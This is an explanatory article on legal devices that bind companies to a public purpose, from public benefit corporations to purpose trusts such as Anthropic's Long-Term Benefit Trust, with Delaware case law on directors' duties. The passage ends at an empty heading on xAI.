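# Companies bound to a public benefit: benefit corporations, controlling nonprofits, purpose trusts and shares held for humanity

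## What are the legal ways to bind a company to a public purpose?

A company bound to a public benefit can make profits for investors, but its founding documents or ownership also commit it to another purpose, such as scientific research, the protection of wild land or the careful development of a dangerous technology. The brewer Carlsberg, the clothing maker Patagonia and the artificial intelligence (AI) developers OpenAI and Anthropic all have such structures. Founders usually adopt them because they expect to sell their stake, retire or be overruled by their investors one day, and want the purpose to continue after that.

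Delaware's law matters most in the United States. An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between its directors and shareholders. Anthropic notes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that most large US companies choose Delaware, as it did.

### The charter, the board and the shares

Founders create a company by filing a charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, which sets the company's purpose, classes of shares and voting rules. Bylaws, which rank below the charter, fill in the detail. A board of directors manages the business, in practice by picking the chief executive and making the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum decides for the board, unless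 the charter or bylaws require more. Whoever chooses three of five directors therefore normally controls the company.

In law, a share is a bundle of economic and voting rights that the company's charter can separate. The economic rights entitle shareholders to part of any dividends the board declares and of whatever is left if the company closes. The voting rights let them elect and remove directors and approve fundamental changes, such as a sale of the whole business. Each share has one vote by default, but the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power, and with whatever economic rights the charter gives them.

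The media company Fox Corporation separates votes from economic rights in the familiar way. A 2024 Delaware Supreme Court opinion describes its Class B shares as carrying one vote each and its Class A shares as carrying almost none. The reverse, a share with votes and almost no money attached, is rarer and matters more here. The leading case is the same court's *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966). Two families owned the grocery company Giant Food, and each elected two of its four directors. To avoid deadlock, they created a single extra share in 1949 that had a face value of $10, paid no dividends and elected a fifth director. The company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky, held it. In 1964 he and the Cohen family's two directors outvoted the Lehrman side to make Danzansky president. Jacob Lehrman sued, arguing among other things that a share with votes and no real stake in the business was illegal. The court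 ruled against him, reading the Delaware statute as permitting stock with voting rights only, just as it permits stock with economic rights only.

Most of the structures below depend on that permission.

### Three changes and two tests

A founder who wants a company to serve a public purpose can change what its directors must consider, who elects and removes them, or who receives the profits. Each of these can be changed without the others. For example, a charity could receive all the dividends from a firm that is run exactly like its competitors, or it could elect the board of a firm whose profits all go to ordinary investors.

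Changing what directors must consider is the lightest of the three methods. The standard objection, which Anthropic makes in explaining its own structure, is that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors who may weigh the public interest still answer to people whose interest is mostly financial. That is an argument for also changing how directors are elected. Redirecting the profits weakens the motive to put money first, at least for the people who would otherwise have received them, and it gives the public something even if the company's conduct never changes.

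How well a legal structure protects a company's purpose depends partly on who can undo it. Founders usually make commitments early, when they have little to give up, and the pressure to drop them comes later, when more money is at stake. If a simple majority of investors can repeal the structure, it binds the company only as long as investors want to keep it.

Courts can enforce a company's duty to the public only if someone brings a case, and whoever brings it must have standing, the legal right to sue over the matter. If nobody has standing, compliance depends on the directors' consciences and on whoever can dismiss them.

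### The devices

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires this balance but gives the intended beneficiaries no right to sue over it. Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Becoming a PBC doesn't change who elects the directors or who receives the profits.

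A controlling nonprofit is a charity that appoints and removes the directors of a for-profit company. It may own most of the shares or hold a special class of shares with the right to elect the board, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. The charity has no shareholders, and the state attorney general oversees it. In Denmark and Germany, industrial foundations often fill the same role by holding a controlling stake in a business. Carlsberg's foundation is a well-known example.

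In a voting trust, shareholders transfer their shares to a trustee, who votes them for an agreed period. Section 218 of the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter requires the agreement to be in writing and the company to keep a copy that any shareholder can inspect. Any group that wants its votes cast as a block can use a voting trust, whether or not it has a public purpose.

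A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it lacks the people who would take a careless trustee to court in an ordinary trust. Delaware gives that role to an enforcer. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, which took effect in August 2025, lets the trust document name the enforcer. If nobody named is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, appoints one. People with a particular interest in the purpose, but not members of the general public, can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the trust document rules that out.

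A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder veto specified decisions, such as a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The holder cannot make the company do anything without further rights.

A profit cap limits how much an investor can receive, and the excess goes to a nonprofit. Unlike the other devices, it affects only how money is distributed.

### Why Anthropic's trust is not a voting trust

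Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Although it is a trust that votes stock, it is not a voting trust in the strict sense of section 218, because no shareholder transferred shares to it. Anthropic amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and issued it only to the trust. *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article on the company's prospectus from shortly before its stock-market debut in November 2026, describes the trust's holding as one special share.

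Jacob Lehrman also argued that Danzansky's share created a voting trust, which would have made it invalid because Delaware then limited voting trusts to ten years. (The present statute lets the parties choose any period.) The Supreme Court of Delaware rejected this argument because the two families still held their own shares and voted them as they pleased. The extra share diluted their influence, as any new voting stock does, but it did not separate their votes from their ownership. Anthropic's other shareholders are in much the same position, though applying the case to them is an inference. Danzansky's share elected one director rather than a majority, but the court's reasoning did not depend on the number.

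A voting trustee votes on behalf of the shareholders who deposited their stock, whereas the trustee of a purpose trust serves the trust's stated purpose. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's arrangement, describe it as a purpose trust under Delaware's statute. Its trustees must use their powers to see that the company pursues profit together with its mission of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

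### A company with one special share

Suppose a Delaware company, Alder Medicines, makes cheap antibiotics. Investors hold 100 ordinary shares, which carry all the economic rights and the right to elect two directors. A trustee holds one special share, which pays no dividends but carries the right to elect the other three. The charter fixes the board at five and has no other special terms.

The trustee's three directors can outvote the other two on prices, products, dividends and the choice of chief executive. The investors cannot dismiss the three merely for decisions they dislike, because under the Delaware Code, when a class of stock elects its own directors, only holders of that class can vote to remove them without cause. If one of the three resigns, the remaining two can fill the seat.

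The investors still receive every dividend that the board declares. They also elect two directors, who attend board meetings and see the board's papers. When the law requires a general shareholder vote, such as on a merger or the sale of substantially all the assets, the investors have 100 of the 101 votes under the default rule of one vote per share. They can therefore block a sale that the trustee's directors want, but they can't initiate one because the board has to propose it.

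Suppose the investors want to eliminate the special share. They need a charter amendment, and the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter sets out the steps. The board must first adopt a resolution that states the amendment and declares it advisable. That takes three votes, so the investors' two directors must persuade one of the trustee's. This is plausible, since directors can lose patience with a mission when the company is short of cash, and the trustee may not notice in time to replace the director. The shareholders then vote, and the investors win by 100 to 1.

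A separate class vote protects the special share, which those steps alone could eliminate. When an amendment would adversely change the powers or special rights of a class, a majority of that class must also approve it. The trustee holds every share in the class, and so can block such an amendment alone. Delaware law provides this protection automatically, and a charter cannot remove it. Under a legal system without such a rule, the founders would have to write a requirement for the holder's consent into the charter.

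But this protection has gaps. The 2024 Supreme Court opinion held that the class vote protects only rights peculiar to a class, not general attributes of stock such as the ability to sue directors. By that reasoning, an amendment that deleted the antibiotics mission from the charter but kept the special share's election rights would probably not require a class vote by the trustee. The trustee would have to rely on its three directors to refuse the resolution.

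Board size is another weak point. If the charter had given the special share "three directors" and left the total to the bylaws, the investors could have used their 100 votes to pass a bylaw enlarging the board to nine, leaving the trustee's three in the minority. A redemption clause would be worse, because it can let directors buy back the special share without amending the charter. Giant Food's charter let four of the five directors buy back Danzansky's share for $10. Mergers follow different rules, so a careful drafter deals with them separately.

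Some founders deliberately include a way out of the commitment. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without its trustees' agreement, as a failsafe because the design was untried.

Suppose that Alder is also a PBC and its directors ignore the public benefit. The trustee can dismiss the three directors it elected, but it cannot sue any of the five directors over the balancing duty unless some of the investors join in. Such a suit requires 2% of the shares, and the trustee owns one share in 101, or just under 1%.

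The type of legal device depends on who holds the special share and what rights it carries. If a charity held the share, Alder would be the subsidiary of a controlling nonprofit. If the trustee holds it for a stated purpose with no named beneficiaries, the arrangement is a purpose trust. If the share carried a veto instead of the right to elect directors, it would be a golden share. The table gives the usual form of each device under US law, but a particular charter or trust document can differ.

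| Device | What directors must consider | Who elects and removes them | Who receives the profits | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders' money, people affected, stated benefit | No change | No change | Board and a majority of voting stock | Shareholders above the ownership threshold |
| Controlling nonprofit | No change | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, so far as its shares carry economic rights | The nonprofit, by giving up its shares or rights | The nonprofit; the attorney general, against the nonprofit |
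| Voting trust | No change | The trustee, with the transferred votes | No change | The parties, by written agreement | The parties |
| Purpose trust | No change | The trustees, if their shares carry that right | Depends on the shares it holds | Whoever the trust document and charter allow | The enforcer |
| Golden share | No change | No change | No change | Board and shareholders, with the holder's consent | The holder |
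| Profit cap | No change | No change | Investors up to the cap, then a nonprofit | Whoever can amend the charter or contract that sets it | The nonprofit, if it has rights under that document |

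## Does company law require directors to put shareholders first?

Delaware law requires directors of an ordinary company to run it for the ultimate benefit of its shareholders. They can still spend money on employees, customers or the public if they believe that shareholders will eventually gain from it, and judges seldom question that belief. The duty constrains directors mainly when they are selling the company or when they openly deny any wish to benefit shareholders.

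### Duties and the tests that courts apply

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. Judges developed both duties case by case. Hamermesh and Strine (2017) trace the word "fiduciary" in Delaware's reported cases to 1841 and find that a Delaware court first applied it to directors in 1888.

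Directors can fall short of these duties and still win in court, because the test a court applies when someone sues them (the standard of review) is often more lenient than the rule for what they ought to do (the standard of conduct). Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery explains this distinction in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024).

Courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, which Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery described in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. If any rational business purpose can explain the decision, the judge will let it stand. A shareholder can overcome the presumption with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision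 had a personal interest in it, lacked important information or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is a much harder test to meet. Courts apply an intermediate test, enhanced scrutiny, to takeover defenses and sales of the company. Directors must show that they acted reasonably and for a proper purpose.

Hamermesh and Strine give two reasons why courts defer to boards. Profitable decisions usually carry risk, so a bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision, and judges trained in law may be poor at telling whether a board thought hard enough. The Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz writes in *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* that this deference shifts attention to the board's decision-making process.

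### Henry Ford's dividends and the Cubs' lights

The best-known statement of shareholder primacy comes from the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Ford Motor earned almost $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, had decided to stop paying special dividends, which had brought shareholders $41 million between 1911 and 1915. He planned to double the factory and build an iron smelter. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the company could have sold every car it made at the old price. John and Horace Dodge, who together owned a tenth of the company, sued.

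Ford had said publicly that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of his industrial system. The judges concluded from his testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with the public. They wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors can choose how to pursue that end but cannot change it. They upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19 million. But they refused to stop the expansion, remarking that "judges are not business experts" and that Ford could raise his prices again.

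In Dodge v. Ford, the court did not need its famous sentence about stockholder profit to order the dividend. By the court's arithmetic, the planned projects would cost about $24 million and leave nearly $30 million in cash, so the directors had no good reason to withhold a large dividend even if every part of the plan was sound. Rhee (2023) calls the sentence gratuitous. Ford could also have defended his plan on commercial grounds. Roe (2021) points out that he had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash for the River Rouge factory. Ford's own account of his motives made that defense harder to believe.

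*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), decided by an Illinois appeals court, shows how much courts can defer to directors. The Chicago Cubs were the only one of twenty major league teams that played no night games at home, and their baseball operations lost money every year from 1961 to 1965. A minority shareholder sued to make the company install lights. His complaint alleged that the team's president, Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the shares, thought baseball was a daytime sport and feared that night games would harm the neighborhood. It also alleged that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether the Cubs would gain financially.

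The court upheld the dismissal before any trial. The judges themselves suggested business reasons for the directors' decision, such as that fans might avoid a stadium in a poor neighborhood and that the company had an interest in the long-term value of its property. They said they would not interfere unless the directors' conduct at least bordered on fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, but they did not say that Wrigley was right. The complaint also failed to allege that night games would earn more than they cost. That defect alone might have justified dismissal, so the case is weaker authority than its fame suggests.

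The two cases are closer than they look, because both courts left the business plan alone and Ford lost only over cash that his plan did not need. Ford had also explained his reasons under oath, whereas the Cubs case ended before Wrigley had to.

### Selling the company

Directors have much less freedom when a company is being sold. In 1985 Pantry Pride, chaired by Ronald Perelman, made a hostile bid for the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board resisted, in part by giving shareholders notes (tradable debt) in exchange for 10 million of their shares. The notes limited Revlon's future borrowing and asset sales. When the board later agreed to waive those limits so that it could sell the company to the buyout firm Forstmann Little, the price of the notes fell by about an eighth and noteholders threatened to sue.

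Forstmann then offered $57.25 a share, against Pantry Pride's $56.25, and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, Revlon gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions at $100 million to $175 million below the value Revlon's bankers gave them, and agreed not to negotiate with anyone else. Pantry Pride went to court and raised its bid to $58.

In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court blocked the arrangements with Forstmann. Justice Andrew Moore wrote that once the break-up of the company was inevitable, the directors became auctioneers who had to get shareholders the best price. A board may normally look after other groups if this brings shareholders "rationally related benefits". Protecting the noteholders during an auction spared the directors a lawsuit but brought shareholders no benefit.

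The *Revlon* decision has led to a great deal of litigation (Terrell, 2024, *Revlon in Review*), but its rule applies only when a company is for sale or its break-up has become inevitable. Directors can often avoid the rule by declining to sell. Laster cites a later case in which the Court of Chancery let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas company, reject an offer above the market price.

### When directors disclaim profit

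Chandler's opinion in the eBay case concerned craigslist, the classified advertising website. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, together owned 71.6% of the shares and ran the site largely as a community service, with nearly all advertisements free. In 2004 eBay bought the other 28.4% from a shareholder who had wanted the site to make more money, and in 2007 it launched a competing site, as its contract allowed.

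The two men responded as directors by adopting a rights plan, or "poison pill", that restricted eBay from buying more shares and from selling its whole stake to one buyer. They also staggered the board's elections so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing a director. They offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its holding to 24.9%. They defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

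Chandler struck down the rights plan and the share issue. He wrote that he admired the wish to serve communities, but the founders had chosen a for-profit company and taken eBay's money. Directors of such a company, he reasoned, must promote its value for shareholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) notes that many commentators took the decision as proof that a for-profit company may have no objective other than shareholder value.

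The facts support a narrower reading. Nobody asked the court to make craigslist charge for advertisements, and Chandler let the staggered board stand, so the two men kept control and could run the site as before. He applied enhanced scrutiny to the rights plan because it was a takeover defense, and he found that their real motive was to punish eBay for competing. He added that under the business judgment rule a court will not question a rational belief that charity, higher wages or a particular culture eventually benefits shareholders. Amy Simmerman, who later helped design Anthropic's trust, was one of eBay's lawyers.

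### Shareholders who own the whole market

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to extend directors' duty to shareholders into something close to a duty to the public. Large institutions own most of Meta's publicly traded shares and invest in many other companies, so their returns depend more on the whole economy than on Meta. McRitchie argued that directors who serve such investors must give up profits made by damaging the economy. He cited news reports that Meta had found that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls and had not acted on the findings. He also compared the $5 billion that the board said Meta had spent on safety with the $44 billion the company spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

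Laster dismissed the suit in 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in that particular company. Most of Revlon's noteholders had been its shareholders weeks earlier, and many probably still were, yet the Delaware Supreme Court gave no weight to their potential losses on the notes. Delaware judges in merger cases had also never asked whether the seller's shareholders owned stock in the buyer. By the same reasoning, directors owe no fiduciary duty to creditors, employees or customers as such. Those groups get their rights from contracts and regulation.

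McRitchie wanted the law to compel boards to reduce harm, and the ruling against him leaves them free to do so when they see a benefit to the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts the result but criticizes the opinion's broad phrasing for casting doubt on that freedom. Laster also noted that Delaware's statute lets founders who agree with McRitchie use the charter to limit a company's purpose or tailor its directors' duties.

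### Strine against Stout

Leo Strine, who led Delaware's Court of Chancery and then its Supreme Court, disagreed with Cornell law professor Lynn Stout about what the older cases establish.

In his 2015 article *The Dangers of Denial*, Strine argued that Delaware directors must make shareholders' welfare their goal and may consider other groups only as a means to it. He relied on court opinions and on shareholders' exclusive power to elect and sue directors, which would be strange if the law expected directors to serve everyone equally. He also thought pretending otherwise was dangerous, because people who trust boards to protect workers and the environment may not press for laws that would protect them. Miller (2023) goes further, calling it shocking that eminent professors still treat the question as open after the Revlon decision.

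Stout argued the opposite in a 2008 article on why professors should stop teaching the Dodge case, and in her 2012 book *The Shareholder Value Myth*. She observed that no Delaware statute requires directors to maximize profits or share prices, and that a company can pursue any lawful purpose. She dismissed the sentence in Dodge as a passing remark by a court in another state. The business judgment rule protects almost any decision that directors make without a conflict of interest, and they can usually avoid the Revlon rule by not selling the company. She also doubted that shareholders have a single interest to maximize, since some want a quick gain while others invest for decades or care how a company makes its money.

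Strine's account better explains what judges write when they must choose between shareholders and someone else. They chose shareholders in Revlon and eBay, and Laster did so again after Stout's death. Strine's account also explains why Delaware created the PBC and its balancing duty. Stout's account better describes what happens to ordinary decisions, nearly all of which stand. It is hard to find a case in which directors without a conflict of interest paid damages merely for being too generous to the public.

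Strine's and Stout's positions are mostly compatible under Laster's distinction between standards of conduct and standards of review, since Strine describes the directors' duty and Stout describes how it is enforced. They still disagree about whether a board can say openly that it is giving up some profit for the public good. Stout's view is that it can, while Strine's is that it can only if it also believes that shareholders will benefit in the end. Since the eBay decision, Strine's view is the safer advice for a Delaware board.

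### Other answers

More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Legislatures passed most of them during the takeover fights of the 1980s. Pennsylvania's statute goes further than most, since under it directors need not treat any one group's interests as dominant. These laws generally permit directors to weigh other interests but don't require it, and they give the other groups no right to sue.

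Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. Shareholders' benefit is the goal, as in Strine's reading of Delaware law, but directors must also consider the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. If a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, its directors must pursue those stated purposes instead. Directors owe the section 172 duty to the company, so an affected community cannot enforce it.

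### A board that delays a profitable product

Suppose Alder Medicines, the fictional antibiotics maker, is an ordinary Delaware company with no special share and no public benefit in its charter. Regulators have approved its new drug, which would earn $200 million in the first year. The directors vote to hold it back for a year while scientists study a rare side effect, and a shareholder sues.

The court would probably dismiss the case if the minutes record that a recall could cost more than the delay, and that doctors who lose trust in one Alder drug may stop prescribing the others. The directors don't have to prove that the delay will be profitable. The shareholder would need other evidence, for example that most of the directors owned stock in a competitor, or that they voted without looking at the test results.

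Now suppose the chair writes to shareholders that the delay will never make them any money and that the board ordered it purely for the patients' sake. The drug, the tests and the cost are the same, but the shareholder can now argue that the directors knowingly pursued a goal other than the shareholders' benefit, which is a form of bad faith. If the court agrees, the directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule, so any competent company lawyer would remove the statement from the letter. The directors might still win even without that protection, because a judge would hesitate to make a company sell a drug that its own board considers unsafe, and directors have no duty to break safety laws for profit.

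A board that worries about safety has more freedom to refuse a sale than to choose a careful buyer. Suppose the board has put Alder up for sale for cash. One bidder offers $50 a share and intends to launch the drug at once, while another offers $46 and promises to finish the tests. Under Revlon the directors cannot accept $46 for the patients' sake, though they could prefer that bid if they had good reason to doubt that the higher bidder would pay. Before they decided to sell, they could have kept Alder independent and justified that choice by the company's long-term value.

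### Directors of charities and trustees of purposes

Directors of a nonprofit also owe duties of care and loyalty, but they have no shareholders to enrich and must use the organization's assets for its stated purpose. If Alder were a charity, the chair's letter would be harmless. Courts generally apply the business judgment rule to nonprofit directors too. Trustees of a purpose trust must follow the trust document and serve its purpose with loyalty and prudence, although Delaware lets the document relax the standard of care but not excuse willful misconduct.

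A company controlled by a charity or trust does not take on these duties. A director elected by a trustee owes the company and its shareholders the same duties as any other director, and someone who sits on the boards of both a charity and its company owes duties to each organization. The controlling holder may also have obligations to the other shareholders. Laster cites an earlier Chancery decision that a controlling shareholder, when voting its shares, must not harm the company or its minority shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. A small shareholder has no such duty and can generally vote in his own interest.

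| Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom | Who can usually sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of an ordinary company | Care, and loyalty to the company's value for its shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders, often on the company's behalf |
| Directors of a nonprofit | Care, and loyalty to the nonprofit's stated purpose | The nonprofit | The state attorney general and, in many states, fellow directors |
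| Trustees of a purpose trust | Prudence, and loyalty to the purpose in the trust document | No named person | The enforcer |

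## What does becoming a public benefit corporation change?

If Alder Medicines were a public benefit corporation (PBC), its chair could write to shareholders, without admitting bad faith, that the board had delayed the new drug purely for the patients' sake. Becoming a PBC gives directors that freedom and also requires them to weigh the public's interests. But few people can enforce this duty, and shareholders can still replace the directors or vote to drop the PBC status.

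### The balancing duty

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Ordinary company law still governs a PBC except where the PBC rules differ. The charter must identify the company as a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, this can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The statute's examples include artistic, religious, medical and technological effects. Founders can choose almost any purpose, and the law sets no minimum for how much good the company must do.

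Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' money, the interests of the people affected and the stated benefit, but it assigns no weights to them. A board that gives up a fifth of the company's profit for the public and one that gives up a thousandth could both claim to have balanced the three.

A court would rarely choose between them. Directors meet their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid any decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Alder's directors study the side effect, the law protects them whether they vote to delay the drug or to launch it at once because the shareholders want the money. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so a founder whose whole fortune is in the company can vote for the profitable option and keep this protection.

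The patients have no claim under section 365 either way, because directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Shareholders need a much larger stake to sue in a large private company than in a large listed one. In a private company worth $10 billion, the plaintiffs must together own shares worth $200 million on the day they file. In any listed company worth more than $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough. A stock-market listing can therefore make the duty much easier for investors to enforce.

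Even a successful suit might bring no money. Delaware lets a charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. For this purpose, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter says it does. Shareholders could still ask the court to stop or reverse a decision.

The board must also send shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must cover the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. It does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though the charter or bylaws can require either.

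### PBCs and B Corps

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is easy to confuse with a "B Corp", which is a company that holds a private certificate from the nonprofit B Lab for meeting its social and environmental standards (Brakman Reiser 2026, *A Tall Order*). B Lab also developed the benefit corporation, an older legal form that many states other than Delaware have adopted. A benefit corporation must aim at a general public benefit, whereas a Delaware PBC must name a specific one.

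A company can be a public benefit corporation (PBC) without being certified by B Lab. A founder can obtain PBC status by filing a document, while certification involves an outside judgment of what the company does. B Lab eventually requires certified companies to adopt one of the legal forms or make comparable changes to their charters, as Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon note in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021). The shoe company Allbirds has had both PBC status and certification.

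Delaware's law also requires less of companies than the model law for benefit corporations. The model law requires companies to report against a standard set by a third party, while Delaware makes this optional. That is one reason Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) ranks Delaware as the friendliest state to companies that want to become PBCs.

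### Joining and leaving

Before 2020, an ordinary Delaware company could become a PBC only if holders of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock agreed, a rule set out in the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). Shareholders who opposed the change could demand appraisal, in which a court set a fair price for their shares and the company had to pay it in cash. A PBC also needed a two-thirds vote to become an ordinary company again.

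Delaware's governor signed House Bill 341 on July 16, 2020. The bill lowered the vote needed to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), or to stop being one, from two-thirds to a majority of the outstanding shares and removed the special appraisal rights, according to Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). The lower vote also applies to a merger that turns a PBC's shares into shares of an ordinary company.

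Suppose Alder's founders own 40% of its shares and outside investors own 60%. Under the old rule, the founders could block an exit because the investors fell short of two-thirds. Under the new rule, the investors have enough votes if the board first proposes the change. Delaware law would have allowed the founders to protect themselves by writing a higher threshold into the charter beforehand.

Easy exit weakens a company's commitment when it matters most, once the stated benefit has become expensive. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute still provides now that companies can abandon the form more freely, and whether its benefits can survive in a listed company. The amendment that made the form less binding also made it more attractive, because a high barrier to leaving discourages companies from joining and the old appraisal rule could have made a large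 listed company's conversion very expensive.

The main remaining obstacle to giving up PBC status is that the board must propose the change. This protects the status only if the people who elect the board want to keep it. In an ordinary PBC, the board is elected by the same shareholders who would vote for the change.

### Selling a PBC

The Revlon rule requires directors to get shareholders the best price once a company is for sale. It follows from directors' duty to shareholders, which the PBC statute changes without making an exception for sales. The statute can naturally be read to let directors weigh the public benefit against the sale price, though this is an inference from the text.

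As a PBC, Alder could therefore turn down the offer of $50 a share and sell for $46 to the bidder that promised to finish the tests, if the board informed itself about both offers and no director stood to gain personally from the choice. If the lower bidder had promised the chair a job, the chair would have a conflict of interest and lose the statute's protection, and a court might review the sale much more strictly.

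Shareholders could still block the lower bid, since a merger normally needs their votes and they might refuse to give up $4 a share. The higher bidder could also offer to buy their shares directly and then replace the board. Whoever bought Alder could drop its PBC status the next day, since the buyer would hold all the votes. If the directors wanted the tests finished, they would need an enforceable promise in the sale contract.

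It is uncertain how a judge would apply the statute to such a sale. Dorff and colleagues name the lack of case law on directors' duties as a main drawback of the form, and cite a 2016 warning by the law firm Gibson Dunn that this gap was especially risky in takeovers and conflicts of interest. Delaware judgments that enforce the balancing duty are still hard to find. The ownership threshold and the protection of directors give shareholders little reason to bring such a case, so the lack of case law may last.

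### What investors paid

Early critics expected investors to avoid companies that might give away some of their profits. Dorff and colleagues tested this by matching Delaware's list of PBCs with PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments. They found 707 funding rounds in 295 PBCs between 2013 and 2019, worth more than $2.5 billion. Annual investment grew from $139 million in 2014 to $871 million in 2019, but ten companies received more than half of the money. The insurer Lemonade alone raised $480 million.

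Of the ten investors whose rounds were largest, nine aimed purely at profit, including Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. One proposed explanation is that such firms accept PBC status, like other terms founders want, because promising startups are scarce.

The paper compares these rounds with nearly 22,000 rounds that the same investors funded in ordinary companies. It leaves out angel investors, who are individuals investing their own money.

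| Type of round | Median for PBCs | Median for ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | $2 million | $2.9 million |
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early-stage venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later-stage venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The gap is modest for seed money and very wide in later rounds, although the later-stage figure for PBCs comes from only 75 deals. Larger rounds were still less likely to have gone to a PBC after controlling for the company's age, industry, funding stage and year. Investors may hesitate to put large sums into an untested legal form, but the results fit equally well with the idea that founders who choose the form tend to build businesses that need less money. The data can't separate the two explanations, because founders chose their own legal form.

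Consumer businesses made up about a third of the PBCs and received about half of the investment. This suggests that some companies use the status as marketing, which critics call purpose washing. Yet a company whose customers care about its mission has a commercial reason to pursue that mission honestly. The study measured how much money PBCs raised and from whom, so it cannot show whether they treated workers, customers or the environment better than other companies did.

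### Missing reports and uneven charters

Dorff and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which J. Haskell Murray found that only 8% of the benefit corporations in his hand-collected sample had produced the required benefit report. The four state laws he examined neither required companies to file the report with the state nor set an express penalty for failing to produce one. His figure comes from the early years of benefit corporations and doesn't establish the current rate for Delaware PBCs, which would be hard to measure from outside because a company can send its statement to shareholders alone.

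Commitments also vary among listed companies, even though these have more lawyers and more people watching them. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* covers all nineteen PBCs that have ever been listed, not counting those that went public by merging with a shell company. The author matched each with twenty ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market, incorporated in the same state, and compared 359 charters. Some PBCs' charters had several provisions that strengthened the commitment beyond the statute's defaults, while others had none. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have such provisions, so some of the weak charters may reflect inexperience. The author concludes that lawmakers should wait before tightening the rules.

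Lemonade went public in 2020 as a PBC, as did the egg producer Vital Farms. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was already listed when its shareholders approved its conversion in 2021. These cases show that public investors will buy and hold such shares. They are weaker evidence of what happens when the mission becomes costly, since for all three companies, selling more products mostly also serves the stated benefit.

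Some PBCs, such as Danone North America and Gap's clothing brand Athleta, are subsidiaries of ordinary companies. A parent that owns all the shares is the only shareholder that could sue over the balancing duty, and it can end the PBC status at any time. In that case, the status adds little beyond publicity unless the parent has made some other binding promise.

### How xAI took and dropped the status

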